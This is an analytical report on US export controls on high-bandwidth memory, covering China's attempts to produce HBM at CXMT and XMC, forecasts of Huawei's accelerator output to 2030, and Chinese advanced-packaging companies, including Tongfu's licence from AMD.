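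AI Frontiers proposes that BIS warn chipmakers, packaging companies and distributors about suspicious orders for products containing HBM, and investigate whether Taiwanese or Korean companies knowingly broke the rules. It says Congress should pay rewards to whistleblowers, as the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do, and raise BIS's budget by 60% to $303 million. It also recommends tighter limits on the equipment that Chinese memory makers can buy.

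The proposals for better enforcement are easier to support because they would work against smuggling by any route and do not depend on knowing exactly how much HBM China can make. But a warning about suspicious orders would not close the legal gap, since a company could examine an order, find that the product was below the accelerator thresholds and ship it lawfully. To close the gap, BIS would have to restrict some packaged products based on the memory they contain. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025, which was partly about memory bandwidth, came close to this.

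### China's request for relief

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the HBM restrictions relaxed as part of a trade deal, according to Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) says China wanted this because the curbs made it harder for Chinese firms to produce their own AI chips. One insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the curbs "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

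Patel and colleagues point out that China did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, and they take this as evidence that memory was its tightest constraint. The inference is reasonable, since a government with one request will probably ask for what it needs most. But negotiators also ask for what they think they can get, and a two-year-old lithography ban with Dutch and Japanese support would have been harder to undo than an eight-month-old rule on memory. The request is also known only from unnamed officials and a newspaper, so there may have been others that nobody reported.

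### Does the control speed up Chinese production?

The main argument against the control is that it gives Chinese memory makers a captive market. While Samsung was selling HBM in China, Huawei had little reason to buy an older and less reliable Chinese product. Once the imports stopped, CXMT and its rivals had a customer that would buy almost anything they could make. Korean companies lost sales and may not get those customers back if the rule is lifted.

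Chinese firms were already working on HBM, however. In July 2024, five months before the rule, the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high-bandwidth memory chips amid US restrictions* reported that Huawei was developing it with a Wuhan foundry, and that JCET and Tongfu were handling the packaging. Huawei called the report a rumour. Even if the report was accurate, it doesn't show that these firms would have developed HBM without the ban, because the industry already expected one. The earlier controls on accelerators had also given China reason to want its own supply of HBM.

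Since the ban, Huawei has announced memory of its own design and looked for ways to use less HBM. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly to Unveil AI Breakthrough, Potentially Cutting China’s HBM Reliance* (2025) describes reports of software that would let AI models run with less of it. Such software would help any company short of memory, but it would also let Huawei get more out of whatever HBM it has.

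The control has very likely made Chinese companies try harder to produce their own HBM. In the first years, the loss of imports far outweighs this extra effort, since 2 million domestic stacks a year cannot replace 11.4 million from Samsung. If Chinese factories eventually make good HBM in large quantities, the control will have delayed China's supply, and some of the effort it provoked will have shortened that delay. Repealing the control now would not undo that effort, because Chinese buyers have learned that the US government can cut off the supply at short notice.

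The control has cost Korean companies less than they feared. In September 2024 they worried that losing China would depress HBM prices everywhere, but a shortage has let memory makers sell nearly everything they produce.

### The rule in 2026

The threshold and the licence exception were still in force in early December 2026. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to either. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's new control on data centres excludes loose HBM, which makes sense because data centres buy finished accelerators. The new rule also keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, on which the control over Korean stacks depends.

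The larger change in 2026 concerned memory already in a package. Nvidia's H200 contains HBM3E, and since January it has been eligible for the case-by-case licence review that Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy six modern HBM stacks attached to an Nvidia processor, even though Huawei cannot buy such stacks separately for its Ascend chips.

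There is a reason to restrict loose HBM stacks even while allowing China to buy H200s, which contain HBM. An H200 adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas loose stacks would let Huawei turn its surplus logic dies into accelerators and improve its own products. AI Frontiers argues that selling H200s makes strict HBM controls more important, since the sales are meant to keep Chinese customers from switching to Huawei. But each H200 sold also reduces the harm that the memory shortage does to Chinese AI companies.

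BIS issued a related temporary general licence in 2024 that lets some foreign companies keep using Chinese factories for work involving HBM, mainly on products for customers outside China. Under the 2024 rule, it expires on 31 December 2026. If BIS lets it lapse, those companies will have to meet the terms of the licence exception, apply for individual licences or move the work.

China could raise the HBM control again in trade talks. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that in late November Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and electronics, while it waited to see how Washington would enforce the new chip rules. Beijing has kept the option of retaliating if further restrictions harm its interests.

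## CXMT's attempt to make high-bandwidth memory in China

With foreign HBM cut off, the number of good accelerators China can make depends increasingly on ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT. Zhu Yiming, a former Silicon Valley engineer, founded the company in 2016 with Hefei's city government. CXMT now makes DRAM for phones, PCs and servers, and had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell more.

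Very little of CXMT's DRAM goes into HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and used only about 5,000 of them for HBM. CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory, but it is still learning to make and stack the dies for HBM.

### The steps and the tools

1. CXMT makes the memory cells on a wafer. HBM dies are three or four times as large as ordinary DRAM dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, so each one is more likely to contain a defect.
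2. Etching machines cut the holes for the TSVs, which have to be deep, narrow and almost identical across the wafer.
3. Deposition machines line each hole with an insulator and a metal barrier, then fill it with copper. A gap in the copper can break the connection.
4. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier, because it is about to become too thin to handle, and grinds the back until about 50 micrometres of silicon remain. A "reveal etch" then removes a little more silicon to expose the ends of the TSVs.
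5. Engineers test the dies and cut the wafer into pieces.
6. A bonding machine stacks eight or more good dies on top of the stack's logic die. Some manufacturers press and heat each die as they add it. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with resin. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear which method CXMT uses.
7. Engineers test the finished stack.

The table combines Epoch AI's list of tools and controls with reports on Chinese suppliers.

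| Tool | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura | Lam covered, Tokyo Electron not |
| TSV lining and filling | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, for some of the films | covered |
| Grinding and polishing | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Hwatsing | limited |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec | none identified | not covered |
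| Cutting | DISCO, Panasonic | AMEC | not covered |
| Stacking with solder | Hanmi | none identified | machines for HBM3 restricted, according to Patel and colleagues |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials, EV Group | Naura, Maxwell | not covered |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto, Camtek | none identified | not covered |

The December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers TSV etchers that are designed for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, vary by less than 2% and etch more than 7 micrometres a minute. BIS chose these figures to describe high-volume production of advanced packages. A machine that etched 6 micrometres a minute would fall outside this entry, but would take only about 17% longer per hole than one at the 7-micrometre threshold. The rule also covers reveal-etch machines that stop at a precise depth and correct for uneven grinding.

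The same rule exempts tools that companies in certain allied countries, including Japan, ship from abroad. Patel and colleagues found in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japan. Epoch AI agrees that CXMT can buy Tokyo Electron's etchers but lists the company's filling machines as controlled, so it is unclear whether CXMT can equip the whole TSV process from Japan.

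BIS also changed which factories count as advanced. Exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese factory that makes "advanced-node" chips, even with tools that they could otherwise sell freely. The old definition covered DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines) of 18 nm or less. A company could avoid that definition by using an older process and still make HBM by stacking the dies. Under the December 2024 version, DRAM is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. A 16 GB stack with a footprint of 110 mm² holds about 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, four times the limit, although each of its eight dies alone would be well under it. BIS amended parts of the rule a month later, in the Federal Register (2025).

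Chinese toolmakers are trying to fill the gaps by adapting what they already sell. Naura, which has about 30% of China's market for etching tools, now offers machines for etching TSVs, depositing films inside them and cleaning wafers before bonding. Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder, and U-Precision sells equipment for HBM packaging, though Tom's Hardware could not establish what that equipment does. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a summary of a Korean newspaper report, also lists AMEC's plasma cutting machines and says that much of the new equipment is still in early validation. Neither source shows that a memory maker uses these tools in mass production. New tools could also slow CXMT's progress at first, because its engineers would have to learn to make a new product on unfamiliar machines.

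### How stacking losses compound

Stacking losses compound in the same way as packaging losses, because one failed layer ruins the whole stack:

| Success rate per die | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Testing the dies first does not prevent these losses, because the joints don't exist until the dies are in the stack.

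Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield on eight-high HBM3 as about 35% for the DRAM dies and 70% for the back end, or roughly 25% overall. A 70% back-end yield implies a 95.6% success rate per die. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would work.

These yields greatly affect output. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 dies of 110 mm², ignoring losses at the edge. At CXMT's modelled yields, 224 of them work, which is enough for 28 stacks, and about 20 of those stacks work. A manufacturer with an overall yield of 70% would get 56 stacks from the same wafer.

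Low die yield limits CXMT's output more than stacking does, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Doubling the die yield to 70% would increase output from 20 stacks per wafer to 39, while raising the back-end yield from 70% to 90% would increase it only to 25. Stacking may still become the larger problem when CXMT moves to 12-high stacks, where Wang and colleagues expect cracking, warping and heat to cause more trouble.

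### What CXMT had achieved by December 2026

In October 2025, Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, made on a 16 nm process, to Huawei and its partners, and planned to start mass production in 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported a delay to the second half of 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to supply even eight-high HBM3 reliably. They thought it might skip HBM3 for HBM3E, the faster generation that customers would want by 2027.

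In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. On 28 October, Reuters reported that the company expected to begin limited production within two months, so the August output was probably a trial run. CXMT had sent several Chinese chip designers samples in two versions, one with changes intended to improve yield.

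About 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, the chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Reuters got these details from two unnamed people, and CXMT did not comment. Wang and colleagues had modelled a similar yield four months earlier for a slightly easier product. This makes the reported yield more believable, though the reporters and the analysts may have spoken to some of the same people.

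A memory maker would not normally start production when it has to throw away or rework most of its output, but CXMT can because its customers are desperate for HBM. Chinese chip companies have been buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more, and Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

CXMT is at least one generation behind, since Samsung is already selling HBM4. But most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 still came from HBM3E, so a Chinese version of it would be useful if it worked well and CXMT could make enough. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume.

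### Ordinary memory pays better

CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. A worldwide shortage has raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and that CXMT earns a much higher margin on ordinary DRAM. Each wafer it switches to HBM therefore reduces its profit.

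As part of its stock market listing, CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) on its DRAM production lines, process upgrades and research. Its prospectus does not mention HBM, but this is weak evidence of what CXMT will do. A company worried about US sanctions has good reason not to advertise an HBM project, and the Chinese government, whose investment funds own a large share of CXMT, wants more HBM regardless of the profit margin. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will increase HBM's share of CXMT's wafers.

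CXMT's shares were trading by August 2026, when *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) described experts as split over whether its stock's rise would last. The listing helps anyone monitoring Chinese HBM because listed companies must publish accounts. CXMT's filings already show that ordinary DRAM made up about 99% of its 2025 revenue. If HBM becomes a large business, it should become harder to hide in those accounts, though CXMT could still report it under a broader heading.

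### XMC and Huawei's unnamed supplier

The second Chinese producer, XMC, is a foundry in Wuhan controlled by the flash memory maker YMTC. It is trying to build HBM stacks with YMTC's hybrid bonding technology, and it bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers a month. As of January 2026 it was still developing its TSV process, according to Tom's Hardware.

XMC also needs a supplier of DRAM dies. CXMT is the obvious one, so XMC could add stacking capacity without adding much to the supply of HBM dies. This may change, since YMTC will use half the capacity of its new plant for DRAM, according to a Nikkei report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

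It is unclear who makes Huawei's memory. Huawei uses its own brand names for the memory in its Ascend 950 series, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the faster 950DT. Downing reports that Huawei ships HBM without naming the source. If no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, Huawei's supply must be small, foreign or both.

Huawei lists the 950DT's memory bandwidth as 4 TB/s from four stacks, so each stack must deliver 1 TB/s. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 TB/s, and CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3. Either the chip contains smuggled foreign stacks, it falls short of its listed speed, or CXMT makes a special design for Huawei with a faster interface. Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to develop custom HBM of this kind. A teardown of a 950DT could settle the question, as one did for the 910C.

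### Two forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that China's own HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascends, five or six times as many:

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
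| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The two forecasts differ mostly because Epoch AI counts Huawei chips that use stockpiled HBM, smuggled HBM or slower memory, and Patel and colleagues do not. For chips with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 is close to Patel and colleagues' 250,000 to 300,000.

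That agreement is partly a coincidence, because the forecasts are for different chips. Patel and colleagues' forecast is for the 910C, which needs eight stacks, while Epoch AI's is for the 950DT, which needs four. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips therefore contain just under a million stacks. Some stacks will also be lost in packaging, and CXMT will sell others to other designers, so Epoch AI's estimate implies that China will make roughly 1.5 million in total. That is about a quarter fewer than the 2 million Patel and colleagues expected.

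Reports from late 2026 suggest that even this may be too high. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator, so HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts in November will not reach customers until spring 2027. Almost all the Chinese HBM in 2026's chips must therefore come from earlier production, which CXMT had trouble stabilising. But domestic HBM accounts for only about 14% of the computing power in Epoch AI's forecast, so a shortfall would barely change the total.

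The stockpile and smuggling figures are at least as uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled HBM from unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, assuming that the HBM sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it went to Huawei. It calls the result "highly speculative". Its total does match the 1.5 million units for 2026 reported by the Wall Street Journal, but that figure is Huawei's own expectation of what it would ship.

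### What the 950PR gives up

Half of Epoch AI's forecast depends on the 950PR, which probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's specifications and a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT and almost as much memory (128 GB versus 144 GB). But its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT and about 3.2 TB/s for the older 910C.

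Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating an answer. Suppose a chip has to read 100 GB of model parameters to produce each token. The 950PR needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to read them, which limits it to 16 readings a second. The 950DT needs at least 25 milliseconds, which limits it to 40. Each reading can serve many users, but the ratio between the two chips stays the same. Processing a prompt depends more on arithmetic speed, which is the same for both chips.

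Huawei designed the 950PR to process prompts, which is a sensible use of the memory it can get. Nvidia sells a chip with nearly identical specifications, the RTX Pro 6000, which also has no HBM. An operator can process prompts on 950PRs and then generate the answers on chips with HBM.

That arrangement still needs chips with HBM. Epoch AI forecasts 750,000 chips of each kind for 2026, but more than half of those with HBM rely on the foreign stockpile or on HBM smuggled in 2025. When the stockpile is gone, Huawei could make more 950PRs but would have fewer chips with HBM to pair them with. Patel and colleagues also point to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from the results. This method depends heavily on work the 950PR does badly. Slower memory is therefore a good substitute for some jobs, but it adds more to the number of Ascends than to what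 Huawei's customers can do with them.

### Epoch AI's model to 2028 and 2030

To estimate what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI modelled its output using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. The main assumptions are:

- CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are forecasts from SemiAnalysis.
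- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.
- XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
- Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.
- Memory remains Huawei's tightest limit, ahead of logic dies and packaging.

The model then splits Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

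| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China's memory production grows quickly in this model, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total gap only halves. In 2028, Nvidia's output reaches nearly 100 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's reaches about 1 million. Huawei's figure is only slightly higher than the 880,000 Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026, when it can also use foreign memory and slower memory.

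The next table shows how the about 100-fold gap in 2028 changes when one assumption is varied at a time. The figures are only a rough guide because they scale the gap in proportion to each change.

| Change | Gap in computing power |
|---|---|
| XMC makes twice as much HBM | 88 times |
| Huawei gets all of CXMT's HBM | 68 times |
| CXMT makes 100,000 HBM wafers a month for the whole period, not just at the end | 60 times |
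| CXMT's yield is half what the model assumes | 200 times |
| Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has 192 GB of memory instead of 256 GB | 133 times |
| Rubin Ultra has 1 TB of memory and twice the computing power of Rubin | 46 times |

CXMT's yield and Nvidia's design choices affect the forecast most, while XMC has little effect. The Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, was originally supposed to have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB because HBM is so scarce. Using less memory per chip would let Nvidia make more chips from the same supply. Although that decision is unrelated to China, it would change the forecast more than giving Huawei every stack CXMT makes.

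Epoch AI treats the wafer forecasts as rates reached at the end of each year and adds the five-month delay. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four, but its estimate for 2028 by only about 40% if production grows steadily.

Nvidia stays about 17 times ahead even when every change in Huawei's favour is combined. The conclusion that Huawei will not match Nvidia by 2028 is therefore much more reliable than any particular figure for Huawei's output. Smuggling would not change that conclusion, since Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled ten times its domestic supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion.

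Huawei could also pair each gigabyte of memory with more computing power, as Nvidia may do. But that takes more logic silicon, so SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit instead of memory.

Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei's chips keep doubling in performance each generation. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

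In absolute terms, though, that would be 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now, and more than half of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Whether this counts as a success for export controls depends on whether they are meant to keep China behind the United States or below some fixed level of computing power.

### Do the tool controls slow CXMT down?

The best evidence that limits on equipment are holding back CXMT's HBM production is that the company can make much more DRAM than it can stack. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity. But in September 2025 CXMT lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and they believed that well-designed controls could slow this conversion "massively". Limits on equipment may also help explain CXMT's low yields.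 Wang and colleagues suspect that these limits, along with a lack of manufacturing experience, are holding back its DRAM process.

Other evidence suggests that CXMT can manage with the tools it has. CXMT expected BIS to add it to the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools, but it was still unlisted in September 2025. Patel and colleagues think that the restrictions on Hanmi's bonding machines don't matter much, because CXMT can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. Allied governments often match US controls months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to buy from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Ordinary DRAM is also so profitable that CXMT would probably have put few wafers into HBM even if it could have bought any tool it wanted.

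If an older bonder or etcher is half as fast as a newer one, CXMT can buy two. But if the older machine produces more defects, buying a second one doesn't lower the defect rate, and in Wang and colleagues' model CXMT loses far more of its output to bad DRAM dies than to bad stacking. So controls on DRAM equipment, and on servicing the lithography machines CXMT already owns, probably have more effect than controls on bonders. CXMT can make some HBM with older tools and stockpiles, but they have not yet been enough to make it cheaply or in volume.

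Controls on the back end could still help with monitoring. CXMT buys most of its tools for ordinary DRAM, so its total spending reveals little about HBM. TSV etchers and machines for stacking thin dies are more specific to HBM, and a rise in deliveries of them to Hefei would be an early sign that CXMT was converting lines to HBM. The US government could ask the Japanese, Korean and European suppliers for those delivery figures even where it does not restrict the sales.

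Monitoring CXMT alone would not be enough, because it doesn't have to do the stacking itself. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their own stacks, but in China JCET and Tongfu are developing TSV and stacking processes to turn CXMT's wafers into HBM. A toolmaker that sells a bonder to JCET or Tongfu may not know whether the machine will be used on memory for Huawei or an ordinary chip for a foreign customer.

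## China's packaging companies and Tongfu's licence from AMD

The four Chinese packaging companies that matter most for AI chips are JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and SJ Semiconductor, a smaller specialist that does most of China's work with interposers. China had 134 packaging plants in 2021, or 28% of the world's, according to Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024). But most of them do simpler work than 2.5D packaging, which joins dies on an interposer.

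### What the four companies can do now

| Company | Yearly revenue | Already working | Announced or under construction | AI customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCET | 43.8 billion yuan (2026 estimate) | multi-die packaging, now moving into mass production | 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai | reported work on Huawei's HBM |
| Tongfu | 32.3 billion yuan (2026 estimate) | multi-die processors for AMD | several expansions, including high-performance computing | AMD; Huawei's chip design arm in 2016 |
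| Huatian | no estimate | mostly conventional packaging | 10 billion yuan second phase, including 2.5D | none identified |
| SJ Semiconductor | 6.5 billion yuan (2025) | 2.5D packaging in mass production | plants costing 9.8 and 10 billion yuan | one unnamed customer with 74% of revenue |

The two estimates and the Huatian project come from *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, a blog post by Liao that draws on Chinese industry news, so they are approximate. Liao also cites reports that Tongfu's plant in Penang, Malaysia, has passed validation for packaging a product with several 3 nm dies.

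Shen (2026) reports in *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* that JCET will spend 7.8 billion yuan ($1.15 billion) on the plant and finish the first phase in the second half of 2028, so it will package no accelerators before then. *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant* (Li, 2026) reports that the plant will also handle memory and car electronics. JCET opened another facility in Jiangyin in June 2026, but *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand* (Li, 2026) suggests that it is mainly for power modules and optical parts.

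SJ Semiconductor has the most relevant experience. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014, and China's main state chip fund, the Big Fund, invested in it, according to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026). The United States put SJ and SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC sold its majority stake in SJ the following year. SJ's largest customer, listed only as "customer A" in its prospectus, is probably Huawei, the biggest Chinese designer of accelerators.

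SJ's revenue quadrupled between 2022 and 2025 despite the listing. It could still get machines from suppliers that US rules don't cover or that had licences. Of the other three, Tongfu is on no US export control list, and JCET and Huatian were not on the Entity List as of late 2025.

Smaller companies, including specialist packagers and start-ups, are also moving into advanced packaging (Li, 2026, *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*). Few of them are likely to package large accelerators soon, but anyone monitoring this work would have to watch far more than four companies.

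### How SJ Semiconductor compares with TSMC

SJ had about 85% of China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024 but only about 8% of the world's, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). That means all Chinese packagers together had a little over 9% of world revenue. Their share of the packages made was probably higher. Chen and Li (2025) explain in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, a digest of SJ's prospectus, that some customers supply their own interposers, so SJ's revenue from those packages doesn't include the most expensive material.

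The prospectus also describes two projects that would add 20,000 wafers a month: 16,000 for 2.5D and a related type of package used in phones, and 4,000 for 3D stacking. Epoch AI's estimate of about 600,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 equals 50,000 a month. SJ's additions would equal 40% of that if they all went to accelerators, but not all of them will, and TSMC is also expanding. SJ started building two further plants in May and June 2026, one in Jiangyin and one in Shanghai.

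SJ Semiconductor's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), its half-year report, gives the stage that each of its processes had reached by the end of June:

| Process | Stage |
|---|---|
| Silicon interposer, up to about three maximum-size dies in area | mass production |
| Interposer made of organic material | small trial production |
| Small silicon bridges embedded under the dies | validated |
| 3D stacking with solder bumps | mass production |
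| 3D stacking with hybrid bonding | validated |

SJ says it is not a generation behind the world's leaders in 2.5D packaging. But by its own figures, its largest silicon interposer in production is about 2,600 mm², compared with about 4,700 mm² for TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in 2026.

This gap doesn't matter for Huawei's current chips. The Ascend 950DT has about 800 mm² of logic and four memory stacks of roughly 110 mm² each, which easily fit on SJ's interposer. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, could need up to 2,700 mm² for its logic alone, and at that size it wouldn't fit. In the first half of 2026, SJ finished developing a silicon-bridge package with an area of six maximum-size dies, which would be large enough. SJ has a little over two years to turn this into a product with a good yield.

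### Is packaging China's tightest limit?

Some Chinese analysts think packaging now limits the supply of AI chips more than anything else. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites a securities industry report's claim that "advanced packaging and testing will determine the upper limit of computing power supply". Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, also identifies packaging as the bottleneck. Patel et al. and Epoch AI say the bottleneck is memory.

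A rough calculation suggests that memory is a tighter limit than packaging. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026. It assumes a packaging yield of 80%, so Huawei's suppliers would have to assemble about 940,000. A wafer holds roughly 20 interposers for a package as big as the 910C's, so the suppliers would need about 47,000 wafers a year, or 3,900 a month. The first of SJ's two expansion projects alone is meant to add four times that capacity.

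SJ's accounts also support this. Revenue from its multi-die packaging rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it was only 2.6% higher than a year earlier, although SJ had just started using a lot of new equipment. The company's overall gross margin fell from 31.8% to 30.1%. A company that controlled the scarcest step in a booming industry would normally be able to raise its prices and use its new equipment fully.

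SJ says that "core materials" for multi-die packaging, which could mean interposers, substrates or HBM, were in short supply. It also lists limited advanced chipmaking capacity as something that could reduce demand for its services. Both statements suggest that SJ was short of parts to package. However, a change in its product mix or in how many customers supplied their own interposers could also have held back revenue, and one company's accounts aren't enough to establish the cause.

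The disagreement is partly about what counts as packaging. If the term includes HBM stacking, it is reasonable to say that packaging limits the supply of accelerators, but that doesn't mean more 2.5D lines would increase that supply.

Better packaging yield would help Huawei even with spare packaging capacity. If HBM is the scarcest part, raising yield from 80% to 90% would produce 12.5% more accelerators from the same memory.

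The companies building new plants are betting that memory and logic will become more plentiful. If CXMT produces as much HBM as SemiAnalysis forecasts, and Huawei's packages grow as planned, 2.5D capacity could well become the limit on China's AI chip production around 2028. Otherwise, much of the new capacity will stand idle, a risk that SJ acknowledges to its shareholders.

### AMD's sale of two plants

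Tongfu learned much of its advanced work from the American chip designer AMD. In April 2016 AMD sold 85% of its only two packaging plants, in Suzhou in eastern China and Penang in Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. AMD kept 15% of the plants, which became joint ventures and continued to package its chips.

According to Wilcox, the Big Fund funded about three-quarters of the purchase through two investment vehicles set up for the deal. Tongfu described the purchase at the time as an "embodiment of national strategy and will".

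The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign takeovers on security grounds, did not review the sale. Wilcox explains that the sale passed as a routine restructuring, in which AMD gave up its last factories to concentrate on design. At the time, American officials saw packaging as low-value work. It probably also mattered that both plants were in Asia, because the committee's powers concern businesses in the United States.

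The sale came with a licence to AMD's packaging technology. AMD told American investors that the licence was perpetual and irrevocable, but did not publish the agreement. Wilcox found the details in a reply that Tongfu sent to China's securities regulator in December 2016:

- The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable. It survives the end of the other agreements between the companies, even if AMD sells its remaining 15%.
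- The joint ventures can use the technology "to provide services to AMD and other customers", with no limit on who those customers are.
- They can use it only for business at the Suzhou and Penang sites, and they cannot transfer the licence.

Under the last condition, Tongfu has no right to use the technology at its other Chinese plants or to pass it to JCET or SJ. But engineers who learn a process in Suzhou can take much of that knowledge to another plant, and AMD would have trouble proving it. It is unclear whether the licence covers the 2 billion ringgit ($454 million) site that the Penang venture announced in 2022.

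### What the licence has to do with Huawei

The same filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, as an important customer of Tongfu, in a passage about the former AMD plants. Wilcox sees a risk of American technology helping China's AI programme. But no public filing that Wilcox reviewed shows that Tongfu has used AMD's technology for any customer other than AMD, and nobody has shown that it has done so for Huawei. When investors asked whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips, Tongfu declined to answer.

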